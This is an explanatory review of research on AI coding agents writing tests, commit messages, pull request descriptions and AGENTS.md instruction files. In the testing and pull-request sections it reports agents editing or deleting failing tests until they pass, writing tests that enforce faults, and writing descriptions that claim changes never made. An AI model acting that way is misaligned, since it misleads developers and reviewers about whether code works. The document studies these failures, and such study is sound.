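In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained or low in stakes, such as throwaway code for an experiment. They also delegated work that bored them and simple work in areas they knew little about. One engineer found the AI tool excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", a criterion that doesn't depend on whether the engineer likes the task.

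Boredom still affected what people delegated. One engineer was less likely to use Claude the more excited they were about a task, and often found it easier to start a task they were resisting by discussing it with Claude. On average, staff said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. Dislike can't explain the other 56%, and even within the 44%, people may have delegated a dull task because it was quick to check. These were employees of an AI company using its own product, so they probably delegated more readily than most developers would.

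How long a task takes by hand also matters. An Anthropic engineer who expected to finish something in less than ten minutes probably wouldn't bother with Claude. This may explain why fewer people in the JetBrains survey used AI for commit messages than for docstrings. Commit messages are dull to write and a one-line summary is easy to check, both of which would predict heavy use of AI, but a developer who has just made the change can type the line in a few seconds.

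Anthropic's staff also estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. Their examples included documentation and testing, which they considered useful but tedious. In those cases, people had skipped the work because they disliked it, so AI produces tests and documents that wouldn't otherwise exist rather than replacing work people were already doing.

Low creative value is harder to separate from dislike as a reason for handing a task over. Microsoft's respondents wanted AI for well-defined chores with little room for creativity, such as setting up environments and monitoring systems. But such tasks are usually dull, which may be why people dislike them. Testing is a mixed case, since writing a check takes no imagination but deciding how a shop should handle a 150 percent discount voucher does.

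There is even less evidence on reward. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* reports that writing new code gave the Microsoft developers in the 2023 survey a sense of accomplishment, a reward from the work itself, and that fewer of them wanted AI to do it. None of the four judgments in the 2025 survey measured outside rewards such as pay, promotion or thanks. The closest is accountability, which 68.8% felt for documentation, compared with 94.9% for coding. Fewer developers may therefore expect credit for good documentation. But if that made them readier to involve AI, low accountability should go with more openness to it, and in the regression it went with slightly less.

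### Would they use AI if it saved no time?

If developers handed tasks to AI mainly to save time, they should lose interest when it doesn't save any. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at METR, comes close to testing this. Its 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the Claude models of early 2025.

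Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. So when developers say they use AI because it is faster, as most of Wu and colleagues' respondents did, they give good evidence that they believe this, but their belief is a poor guide to how much time they save.

Despite the slowdown, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues considered whether the developers were accepting slower work because it was easier. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and, to a small extent, idle. Such work could well feel easier even when it takes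 longer.

Becker and colleagues class this explanation as unclear, and the trial can't settle it. The developers thought they were saving time, so they didn't believe they were giving up speed for comfort. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which most participants preferred GitHub Copilot even though it didn't improve their completion time or success. To show that people will knowingly give up time to avoid tedium, researchers would have to tell them how long each option takes and then let them choose.

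METR had trouble with its next experiment because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. The larger study began in August 2025 and eventually covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

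Developers cited both time and effort. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Another said "my head's going to explode" if they did too much the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR paid by the hour, so developers didn't lose pay on slow tasks, but it had cut the rate from $150 to $50, which probably made them less patient. METR believes they were reluctant mainly because they now expected more from AI.

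METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for developers from the first trial (plausible range from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). It considers both figures unreliable because developers probably held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. Agents can now finish much longer tasks, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools.

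These refusals are hard to put down to dislike of the tasks, because the participants were open-source contributors who chose the tasks themselves, on projects they knew. Some had instead come to dislike doing the work by hand. Dislike may therefore be partly a result of using AI as well as a reason for it, since work that was once acceptable can become tedious when there's an easier way. The surveys by JetBrains and Microsoft can't detect this because each questioned people only once.

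### Work that feels pointless

How people feel about a task is more strongly linked to whether they would hand it over among workers in general than among developers. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 people in the United States about 171 computer-based tasks from 22 occupations. Each person rated only tasks they knew well, for a total of 620 ratings.

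The study builds on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", jobs that seem pointless even to the people doing them. Ghia and colleagues applied the idea to single tasks. Workers rated how far they agreed with five statements about a task: it felt pointless, nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, it didn't contribute to the organisation's goals, they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and they did it only for bureaucracy or appearances. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into one score.

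Workers then rated how much they would want AI to do the task, assuming it could do it completely. That assumption, which the JetBrains question didn't include, removes distrust as a reason for saying no. For each standard deviation increase in pointlessness, the rating was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). The analysis accounted for which task people were rating, so the result isn't explained by some tasks being duller than others. However, it rests on fewer than four ratings per task.

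This seems to conflict with the Microsoft survey, in which developers were more open to AI on tasks they valued. But the questions were different, and people can want AI's help with important work and also want to be rid of work they consider pointless. The tasks that scored as most pointless also tended to be routine ones that matter a lot to the client, such as processing loan applications or preparing legal documents. Ghia and colleagues warn that work can feel meaningless and still serve a purpose. Their score probably measures monotony as well as uselessness, which would make it more relevant to software tests than its name suggests.

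Workers also thought that the more pointless a task was, the less they needed to be involved when AI assisted with it (−0.216 points per standard deviation). For such tasks they preferred an AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about whether it was precise or could explain itself. That attitude would seldom do much harm when developers hand over a commit message, but it would be riskier with a test, because a wrong test can hide a fault in the code it checks.

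## What happens when AI writes the tests?

AI agents now write tests that nearly always compile, run and pass, but these tests are less reliable at finding faults. A test finds a fault only if its author knows what the program should do, and an agent often works that out from the code itself. If the code is wrong, the test can be wrong in the same way.

### Why developers find testing tedious

JetBrains' respondents were most willing to delegate writing tests, and an earlier survey helps to explain why. For *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing*, Straubinger and Fraser (2023) surveyed 284 software professionals recruited through Prolific and found that 58% preferred writing code to writing tests. But only 34% wanted to spend less of their day on testing, while 42% wanted to spend more and 24% were content.

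People who wanted to test less mostly said that they disliked testing or preferred coding (70 answers). Others had no working test process or infrastructure (30), or had more important work and deadlines to meet (21). Nineteen called testing boring, frustrating or repetitive. Much of the tedium seems to come from testing by hand, where someone clicks through the program again after each new version. Although 56% of respondents tested by hand, only 24% listed it among the kinds of testing they most wanted to do. The figures for unit tests were almost equal, at 52% and 49%. AI tools mostly write unit tests, so they may be writing the tests that developers mind least.

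Nearly 60% of respondents also said they would test more if their companies valued it more. Developers can show people a feature they built, but good tests mostly prevent problems, so nobody sees the result. Still, about half said they tested for personal satisfaction, and one called it "a fun puzzle to figure out".

Microsoft's developers gave similar reasons in 2023. One of Khemka and Houck's respondents called unit testing "a monotonous process". Another said that testing a new feature took about as long as building it, and that most test code was predictable, so AI could write it once the feature was finished. Many people now work in that order, which makes faults harder to catch.

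### From an idea to a working test

AI does some steps of writing a test for `discount` much better than others. The first step is choosing what to test: an ordinary 10 percent voucher, the limits at 0 and 100 percent, and perhaps the 150 percent voucher. A model can list such cases from the code in seconds. It is less likely to include cases that depend on how the shop works, such as a customer using two vouchers on one coat, unless someone has written them down. Each case then needs inputs, here a price and a percentage. Developers can easily leave these to AI, even when a test needs a fake database with a thousand customers.

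Deciding a test's expected result is harder than choosing its inputs. Testers call the source of the right answer an oracle. Anyone who knows what a discount is can work out that 10 percent off 200 leaves 180. But if a voucher offers 150 percent off, only someone who speaks for the shop can decide what the result should be.

AI agents can easily write tests that run, but those tests don't always check what changed in the code. In *TestEvo-Bench*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) asked four combinations of agent and model to write tests for new behaviour in 746 tasks based on real changes to open-source Java projects. On average, at most 2.3% of the tests failed to compile and at most 0.4% failed when run on the new code. The best agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, succeeded 77.5% of the time, where success meant that a test passed on the new code and failed on the old. Nearly all their other tests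 passed on both versions, so they didn't check what had changed. Limiting spending to $1 per task cut Claude Code's success rate by more than a third.

A failing test shows only that the test and the code disagree. A developer would investigate which is wrong. Most AI test generators treat the code as correct, so they rewrite the test or throw it away. An agent that can change both can avoid investigating by deleting the test or editing its expected result until it passes, and researchers have seen agents do this.

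Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, looked for weakened tests in 391 Java projects. They compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving agents with 95,759 that showed no trace of an agent. Of the existing tests modified in the first group, 0.79% lost all their checks, compared with 0.49% in the second. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may only reflect checks that moved to another part of the test code. The figures therefore don't show that agents generally weaken tests more often than people do.

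Tests also need updating as the program changes. If Ana adds a third input to `discount` for the currency, every old test fails at once, and an agent can work through the failures. A test that still passes but no longer checks what it should is harder to notice. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from jsoup, a library that processes web pages. The developers changed where jsoup puts line breaks, but one test removed all line breaks before comparing results, so the change couldn't make it fail.

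Shang and colleagues gave agents 314 code changes and asked them to find and update the affected tests. They scored the search with F1, a measure that falls when an agent misses an affected test or flags an unaffected one. All seven combinations of agent and model scored between 45.7% and 49.4% overall, but only about 36% on tests that still passed but had gone stale. The agents mostly ran the tests and fixed whatever failed, which can't uncover a stale test.

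Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests involving agents with human-written ones of the same size in the same project. Those involving agents were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test and 5 to 8 points less likely to modify one. A test suite that mostly grows will take more work to maintain, though these figures don't prove that the agents neglected tests that needed changing.

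### When the code is wrong

Suppose Ana asks an agent for the `discount` function and gets this:

```python
def discount(price, percent):
    """Return price reduced by percent (0 to 100)."""
    return price - percent
```

The function subtracts the number instead of the percentage. Four possible tests give different results:

| Test | On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
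| `discount(100, 10) == 90` | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| `discount(200, 10) == 190` | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| `discount(200, 10) == 180` | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| `discount(200, 10) == 170` | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

The weak test uses a price of 100, where subtracting 10 and subtracting 10 percent both leave 90, so it can't tell the faulty code from the correct code. An author who runs the faulty code at a price of 200, sees 190 and records it as the expected result has written a fault-enforcing test. If the author instead works from the shop's intended 10 percent discount, the expected result will be 180 and the test will expose the fault. When a colleague later corrects the formula, the fault-enforcing test will fail, making it look as if the correction has broken something.

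The names for these four kinds of test come from Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They inserted small faults into 145 real pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote tests from the faulty code. It had up to six attempts to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines.

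Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, were fault-enforcing, and only 2.4% to 4.8% were fault-revealing. Most of the rest were weak or invalid. In one fault-enforcing case, from SciPy, an inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

Fault-enforcing tests also tended to survive later changes to the code. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test through the project's subsequent changes, which typically covered four to nine months. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault present. Most of the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code, and almost none had begun to detect the fault.

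These percentages apply only to tests of code that is already faulty, and the faults were artificial. Correct code has no fault to enforce, so the share of all AI-written tests that enforce a fault must be much lower. A stronger model might notice more of the faults, but it would not solve the whole problem, because a tool that keeps only passing tests discards every test that reveals a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues could count such tests only because they kept some that an ordinary tool would have thrown away.

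*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether it helps to write tests before code, using five models on short programming tasks. The study used faulty solutions that the models had written, excluding those whose faults were easy to detect. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, as it would if a developer asked for a function and then for its tests, the tests caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model saw only the task description.

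When the model had both the description and the code, its tests were barely better than tests written from the code alone, so it seems to have relied on the code and largely ignored the description. Asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap either. Descriptions that the researchers had deliberately made vague still worked better than the code. The tasks were small and most of the models were cheap, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's best agents. Even tests written from the description alone missed three-quarters of the faults, though the researchers had selected faults that were hard to catch.

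A small pilot, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), points the same way. Five models received written requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library, without the code, and wrote the expected test results. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's actual behaviour. However, the researchers wrote the requirements themselves after seeing the bug fixes, and most teams don't have requirements that clear.

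### Why high coverage can mislead

Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. `discount` has only one working line, so any test that calls it has 100% coverage, even if the test never checks the result. Coverage shows which code is untested, but not whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong.

The mutation score is a stricter measure. A tool inserts faults into the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty version, called a mutant. The score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. The table shows what the correct function and four mutants return for three sets of inputs.

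| Version of `discount` | `discount(100, 10)` | `discount(200, 10)` | `discount(200, 80)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 180 | 40 |
| Subtracts the number | 90 | 190 | 120 |
| Adds the percentage | 110 | 220 | 360 |
| Returns the amount saved | 10 | 20 | 160 |
| Never takes off more than 50 percent | 90 | 180 | 100 |

A single test at 100 and 10 has 100% coverage but catches two of the four faults, for a mutation score of 50%. Adding a test at 200 and 10 raises the score to 75% without changing coverage. The test at 200 and 80 catches all four faults alone, because each fault changes the result for those inputs.

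Agents' tests show a similar gap between coverage and fault detection. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, new tests that passed ran about 74–78% of the relevant code but caught only 55–57% of the inserted faults. When agents updated existing tests, the tests ran about 79% of the code and caught about 45% of the faults. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, average coverage was between 95% and 99% whether the models wrote tests from the description or after the code, but the tests written from the description caught far more faults.

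The mutation score also has a limit. It measures how well tests detect changes to the present code, so if that code is wrong, it counts the correct version as a fault. The test that expects 190 would even raise the score by rejecting the right formula. A team therefore needs a source of expected results other than the code, whichever measure it uses.

### AI-written tests at work

Meta has published two trials that show how industrial practice has changed. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the company used from October to December 2024. A model inserted privacy-related faults into the code, such as one that might expose personal data, and kept those that no existing test caught. It then wrote tests to catch them. The tool went through 10,795 classes (self-contained units of code) and produced 571 tests. If Meta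 had kept only tests that covered lines existing tests didn't run, it would have discarded 277 of them.

Engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the AI-generated tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The tool generated tests on the assumption that the existing code was correct, so they could catch future mistakes but would miss those already there. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls this limitation the "Regression Only Trap", where a regression is something that used to work and has stopped working.

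Meta's newer system looks for tests that fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works when an engineer submits a change. In the more successful version, a model reads the code, title and summary to infer what the engineer intended, then lists ways the change could go wrong. For each risk, it builds a faulty version of the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code but fails on the faulty version. The system then runs these tests on the engineer's change. A failure might mean a bug, or it might come from a change the engineer wanted. Automated checks remove the least convincing failures, and an engineer receives a short message asking whether the new behaviour was intended.

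The Meta researchers analysed 22,126 generated tests across all the methods they compared. They contacted engineers about 41 suspicious results, of which eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Four out of five messages were false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one. Every test must pass on the old code, so this version of the system wouldn't catch the fault in a `discount` function that Ana's agent had just written.

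Outside Meta, Milanese and colleagues provide the broadest picture of the tests that agents write in practice. In a typical project, 55% of agents' pull requests changed test code, compared with 46% of human-written ones of the same size. The tests were very similar, with about 12 lines and 2.4 checks each whether an agent or a person wrote them. Of the tests that agents added, 6.4% contained no explicit check, compared with 10.6% of those that people added. However, people more often put checks in a separate helper function, and the researchers didn't count those. There was no clear difference in how much of the new code the tests ran.

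This is reassuring about their form, but Milanese and colleagues didn't measure whether the tests caught faults. The comparison also included only merged pull requests, so it may have left out the worst work.

The tests AI agents write don't always run the new code that existing tests miss. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) is a study of 4,882 pull requests from five agents. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary of the results, a project's existing tests ran 61.5% of the agents' new lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. When an agent changed both code and tests, its tests increased coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

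Including tests doesn't seem to have much effect on whether maintainers accept an agent's work. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete than those without, but were merged at largely similar rates.

### Are tests safe to delegate?

The main argument for delegating tests is that a computer can run them, so a test that doesn't compile fails immediately, whereas a wrong docstring produces no error. Many AI-written tests are useful even though they only record what the code does now. If `discount` is correct, a test copied from its behaviour will fail when Ana's colleagues break it.

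People's own tests aren't a very high standard, either. In Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment, the projects' existing tests missed 41% of the inserted faults in SciPy, 46% in Qiskit and 84% in pandas. Anthropic's engineers also reported that AI sometimes writes tests that nobody would otherwise have written.

The counterargument is that running a test shows only whether it agrees with the code. If Ana writes the code herself, an AI-written test is at least a second opinion, and she may notice that 190 is the wrong answer. If an agent writes both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the test will pass. JetBrains estimates that agents produced nearly half of professional developers' code in mid-2026, so this situation is becoming common. If people no longer read all the code, the tests may be the last place where someone states what the program is supposed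 to do, so on this view developers should delegate them last.

The evidence supports both arguments, but for different parts of the work. Agents can choose inputs, write test code and run the tests at little risk, because mistakes there usually show up as errors. Handing over expected results is riskier, because a wrong one can go unnoticed for months. Stronger models may do better than the small ones in these experiments. The docstring of `discount` mentions a percentage, and a careful agent could notice that the code doesn't calculate one. But that won't help if the agent then rewrites the failing test to make it pass.

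Ana could make the decisions herself and still hand over most of the typing. Before the agent writes any code, she could note that 10 percent off 200 is 180 and that a discount above 100 percent is an error. The agent would turn those notes into tests and add cases of its own. For the added cases, Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to compare the expected values with the specification or the description of the change, not with the code's output. They also suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code. Ana would then get a question about whether 10 percent off 200 should be 190, which she could answer in seconds.

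## What happens when AI writes the documentation?

AI makes documentation quicker to write, so projects get more of it. The text is usually accurate about what the code does. AI is worse at explaining why someone wrote the code that way, because the code often doesn't show the reason. Mistakes can also last longer in documentation than in tests, because a wrong description doesn't stop the program from running.

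### Why people write too little of it

Suppose Ana could spend 20 minutes writing a page about how vouchers work in the shop, and the page would save ten colleagues ten minutes each over the next year. The team would save 100 minutes in exchange for 20, but Ana would only lose time, because she already knows how vouchers work. If she's busy, she will probably skip it, and her colleagues will do the same when it's their turn.

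Economists call something like Ana's page a public good, because one person's reading it doesn't use it up for the next and nobody pays to read it. Individuals tend to supply too little of such goods, which is why towns pay for street lighting out of taxes. An employer could reward good documentation, but a missing page is hard to notice, since a colleague who loses ten minutes rarely reports it. Pride in the work doesn't make up for the lack of reward either, because Microsoft's developers identified with documentation less than with any other task.

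If an agent can draft a page of documentation in a minute, a developer may well produce it even though others get the benefit. The supply of documentation seems to have grown. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 33,097 pull requests by coding agents in popular open-source projects and found that 41.5% changed documentation. They consider that high compared with how often earlier research found that people update comments.

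But AI reduces only the work of drafting. Someone still has to check the page, and everyone who uses it has to read it. Ana does hardly any of that reading, so easier drafting could take a team from too few documents to too many. Readers of an AI-written page also can't infer that somebody thought the subject was worth twenty minutes, as they could when people wrote the pages themselves. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri and colleagues use "workslop" for output that looks useful but lacks substance, so that the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo it. They also warn that documentation falls further behind as AI speeds up changes to the code.

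### What AI can learn from the code

For each kind of text, AI can get some of the content from the code but would need a person or another record for the rest. The table uses the shop's `discount` function.

| Text | What the code shows | What the code doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | This line divides by 100 | Nobody should round here, because the checkout rounds later |
| Docstring | The function takes a price and a percentage and returns a lower price | Whether the shop allows vouchers above 100 percent |
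| README | How to install the shop's software and run its tests | Who the software is for, and why it handles only one currency |
| Commit message | The function now rejects percentages above 100 | A customer used a 150 percent voucher and the shop ended up owing money |
| Pull request description | Which files changed and which tests are new | The team considered rejecting such vouchers at the checkout and decided against it |

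AI-written comments often only restate what the code does. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) has a category for excessive documentation in agents' changes, which includes comments that explain obvious code and comments on what changed instead of why. An example would be "Subtract the discount from the price" beside a line that does exactly that. When a model goes beyond the code, it may make things up. *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation* (2025) warns that AI-written comments can contain statements that are unrelated to the code or impossible to verify.

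A docstring can make a fault look intentional, much as a test that enforces the fault does. A model given only the faulty version of `discount` may write "Return price minus percent", which describes the code correctly.

A developer or an agent can check a README's installation commands by running them, but they can't check its description of what the project is for that way, and a model that has seen only the code has to guess at that. Error rates for AI-written comments, docstrings and READMEs are hard to find. Researchers have studied commit messages and pull request descriptions more closely, probably because they can compare each one with the specific change it describes.

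### Commit messages

Agents write much longer commit messages than people do. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two within the same open-source repositories between June 2025 and August 2026. The typical message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. People's messages have grown from a median of seven words in 2020–21 to nine, though AI tools that left no signature may have written some of them.

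The longer messages describe the change at least as well. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), agents' commit messages scored 0.72 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and people's scored 0.68. In *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation* (2025), human raters also preferred AI's messages to those the developers had written. But the raters were two of the paper's authors, who judged each message with the code change in front of them. That setting favours a complete account of what changed, and gives raters little basis for judging whether the reason given for the change is right.

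Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation*, give an example of an AI-written commit message that left out the reason for a change. Users of the open-source project Apache Isis had reported that it was running out of memory because it kept creating new copies of a helper object. The fix updated an outside library, javassist. The AI-written message correctly recorded the old and new version numbers but didn't mention memory. A tool that tried to match the bug report to its fix then ranked the right commit 249th.

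The developer's own message was no better: "Bumping version of javassist to latest." The reason was in the bug report, but neither the developer nor the AI included it. Zhou and colleagues built a system that drafts a commit message with a probable reason, compares it with bug reports and revises the reason. Across six projects, it ranked the right commit first for about 89% of the reports. This shows that the system is good at matching commits to bug reports, but not that its reasons are true, because it used the bug report to revise each one.

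Agents often do give reasons for their changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 70.4% of 2,823 agent-written commit messages covered both what changed and why. This figure doesn't distinguish reasons taken from a developer's request or a bug report, which may be right, from reasons the agent inferred from the code. Reviewers accepted 45.6% of the pull requests with these fuller messages and 58.0% of those with poorer ones, perhaps because harder changes need more explaining.

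### Pull request descriptions

Reviewers rely on a pull request's description to understand the change, so an inaccurate one does more immediate harm than a dull commit message. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) automatically scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) as having descriptions that clearly did not match the code.

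The true share is probably higher than 1.7%. When the researchers read 600 pull requests themselves, they found that the score had caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. The 1.7% also leaves out descriptions that were partly wrong. Of 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions the researchers sorted by hand, 45.4% claimed changes the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out important changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder text.

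Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. They may not have spotted the errors, though. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those, so many may have been unfinished work that nobody would have merged anyway. The 115 flagged pull requests that maintainers merged are more worrying, because their misleading descriptions are now part of the projects' histories.

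Agents also differ in how they lay out pull request descriptions. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that Codex used the most headings and lists, and that better-structured pull requests got faster responses. But half of Codex's pull requests were resolved within about a minute, which is too short for much reading, so whoever merged them had probably looked at the work beforehand or hadn't looked closely at all. Codex also made smaller changes, and the researchers note that simpler work could explain the speed.

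### A wrong docstring breaks nothing

Suppose the shop starts to receive discounts as fractions, so that 10 percent arrives as 0.1. A colleague changes the last line of `discount` and leaves the rest:

```python
def discount(price, percent):
    """Return price reduced by percent (0 to 100)."""
    return price - price * percent
```

The old unit test, which expects `discount(200, 10)` to give 180, fails immediately because the function now returns −1800. The colleague sees the failure and changes the test to use 0.1. No test checks the docstring, so every test now passes while the docstring still gives the range as 0 to 100. A month later, someone who trusts the docstring passes in 10, and the shop owes a customer 1,800.

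An agent that made the same change would probably notice a docstring one line above its edit. It would be less likely to open a README in another folder or a help page that mentions percentages, unless someone asked it to.

AI-written documentation is harder to check than AI-written tests. Running a test at least shows whether it agrees with the code. To check a description of the code, someone has to read it and compare the two. To check an explanation of why the code was written that way, they need to remember the decision or find a record of it. Errors are also easy to miss, because a wrong explanation can be as fluent as a right one.

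Computers can do part of the checking. Python can run examples in a docstring, so a line showing that `discount(200, 10)` gives 180 would have failed along with the test. *CASCADE* (2026) generates tests to find mismatches between code and documentation. But such methods can check only statements about behaviour, not whether the team rejected another design because it was too slow.

Agents could also compare documentation with code as they work, but they seem to do this rarely. Gao and Chen analysed 557 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents and found no case in which an agent explicitly used a document to check whether code was correct. Agents were also less likely than usual to run tests in the three steps after consulting documentation.

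### Documents written for agents

In the same sessions, agents mostly used documents written for agents or by them. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of the times they read, searched or edited documentation, and their own working notes, such as plans and logs, for another 25.1%. Reference pages on how to call a piece of software, which documentation research has long focused on, made up 1.3%. Gao and Chen couldn't count docstrings or websites, so agents use more conventional documentation than these figures show.

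An instruction file is a text kept with the code, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent's software loads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one. Ana's might contain these lines:

```
Run the tests with: pytest tests/
Discounts above 100 percent are an error.
Never round prices before the checkout.
```

An agent could work out the first line by looking around the project, but someone has to supply the other two.

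The public good problem largely doesn't apply to instruction files, because a developer who writes one gets much of the benefit herself: her own agent may do better work. That may be why people keep adding to them. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the average file more than tripled in length over its life. It's easy to add a line but risky to delete one without knowing why it's there, and only 0.9% of the instructions had a recorded reason. Two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared when someone rewrote most of the file at once.

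Chakrabarti then had AI models maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds. Without notes on the reasons, the set grew to about three times the size of a reference set. With notes, it ended 1.4% larger than the reference and worked equally well.

### Do instruction files help?

The evidence is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new tasks from twelve projects whose developers had written instruction files for agents. The agents attempted every task both without an instruction file and with an AI-written one, and they also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own files.

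AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, too little to distinguish from chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. The developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones.

The files failed even though agents followed them. Agents used the tools a file named, ran more tests and searched more of the project, and this extra work raised the cost. Nearly all the files from three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but agents with an overview didn't reach the relevant files any sooner. They could learn the project's layout by reading the code, so a summary added little. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out AI-written files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that agents can't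 find elsewhere.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that these project instruction files saved time. They had Codex redo 124 small pull requests with and without the files, and the median run took 70 seconds with them and 99 without. Codex also generated 17% less text in the median run, though the total amount it read and wrote barely changed. The researchers checked 50 results for obvious failures but didn't test whether the code was correct. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that such files didn't measurably improve correctness in three Python projects, but one way of supplying them reduced needless test runs.

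Instruction files may make agents faster on some tasks, but there is little sign that they make the work more correct. These studies mostly judged correctness by whether tests passed, which could miss some of the benefit, such as when an agent follows a rule about where to round prices that no test covers. The agents in Gloaguen's experiment also used models from 2025, and newer models may need less guidance or make better use of it.

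### When the instructions are out of date

An outdated instruction file can do more harm than an outdated docstring, because agents tend to follow it even when the code contradicts it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 40 small Python projects, built so that the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. When the agents added a feature, 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

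Xu and Wu trace this to training. AI developers train models to rank instructions above text they come across while working, so that a malicious web page can't redirect them. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as text it came across.

One sentence in the user's settings, telling agents to follow the code when it disagrees with the file and to report the conflict, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the file was the outdated source in every project. If Ana's file correctly calls discounts above 100% an error and the code wrongly allows them, the same sentence might lead an agent to repeat the code's mistake. The instruction to report the conflict is therefore at least as valuable as the instruction to follow the code, because the report lets Ana know she has a decision to make.

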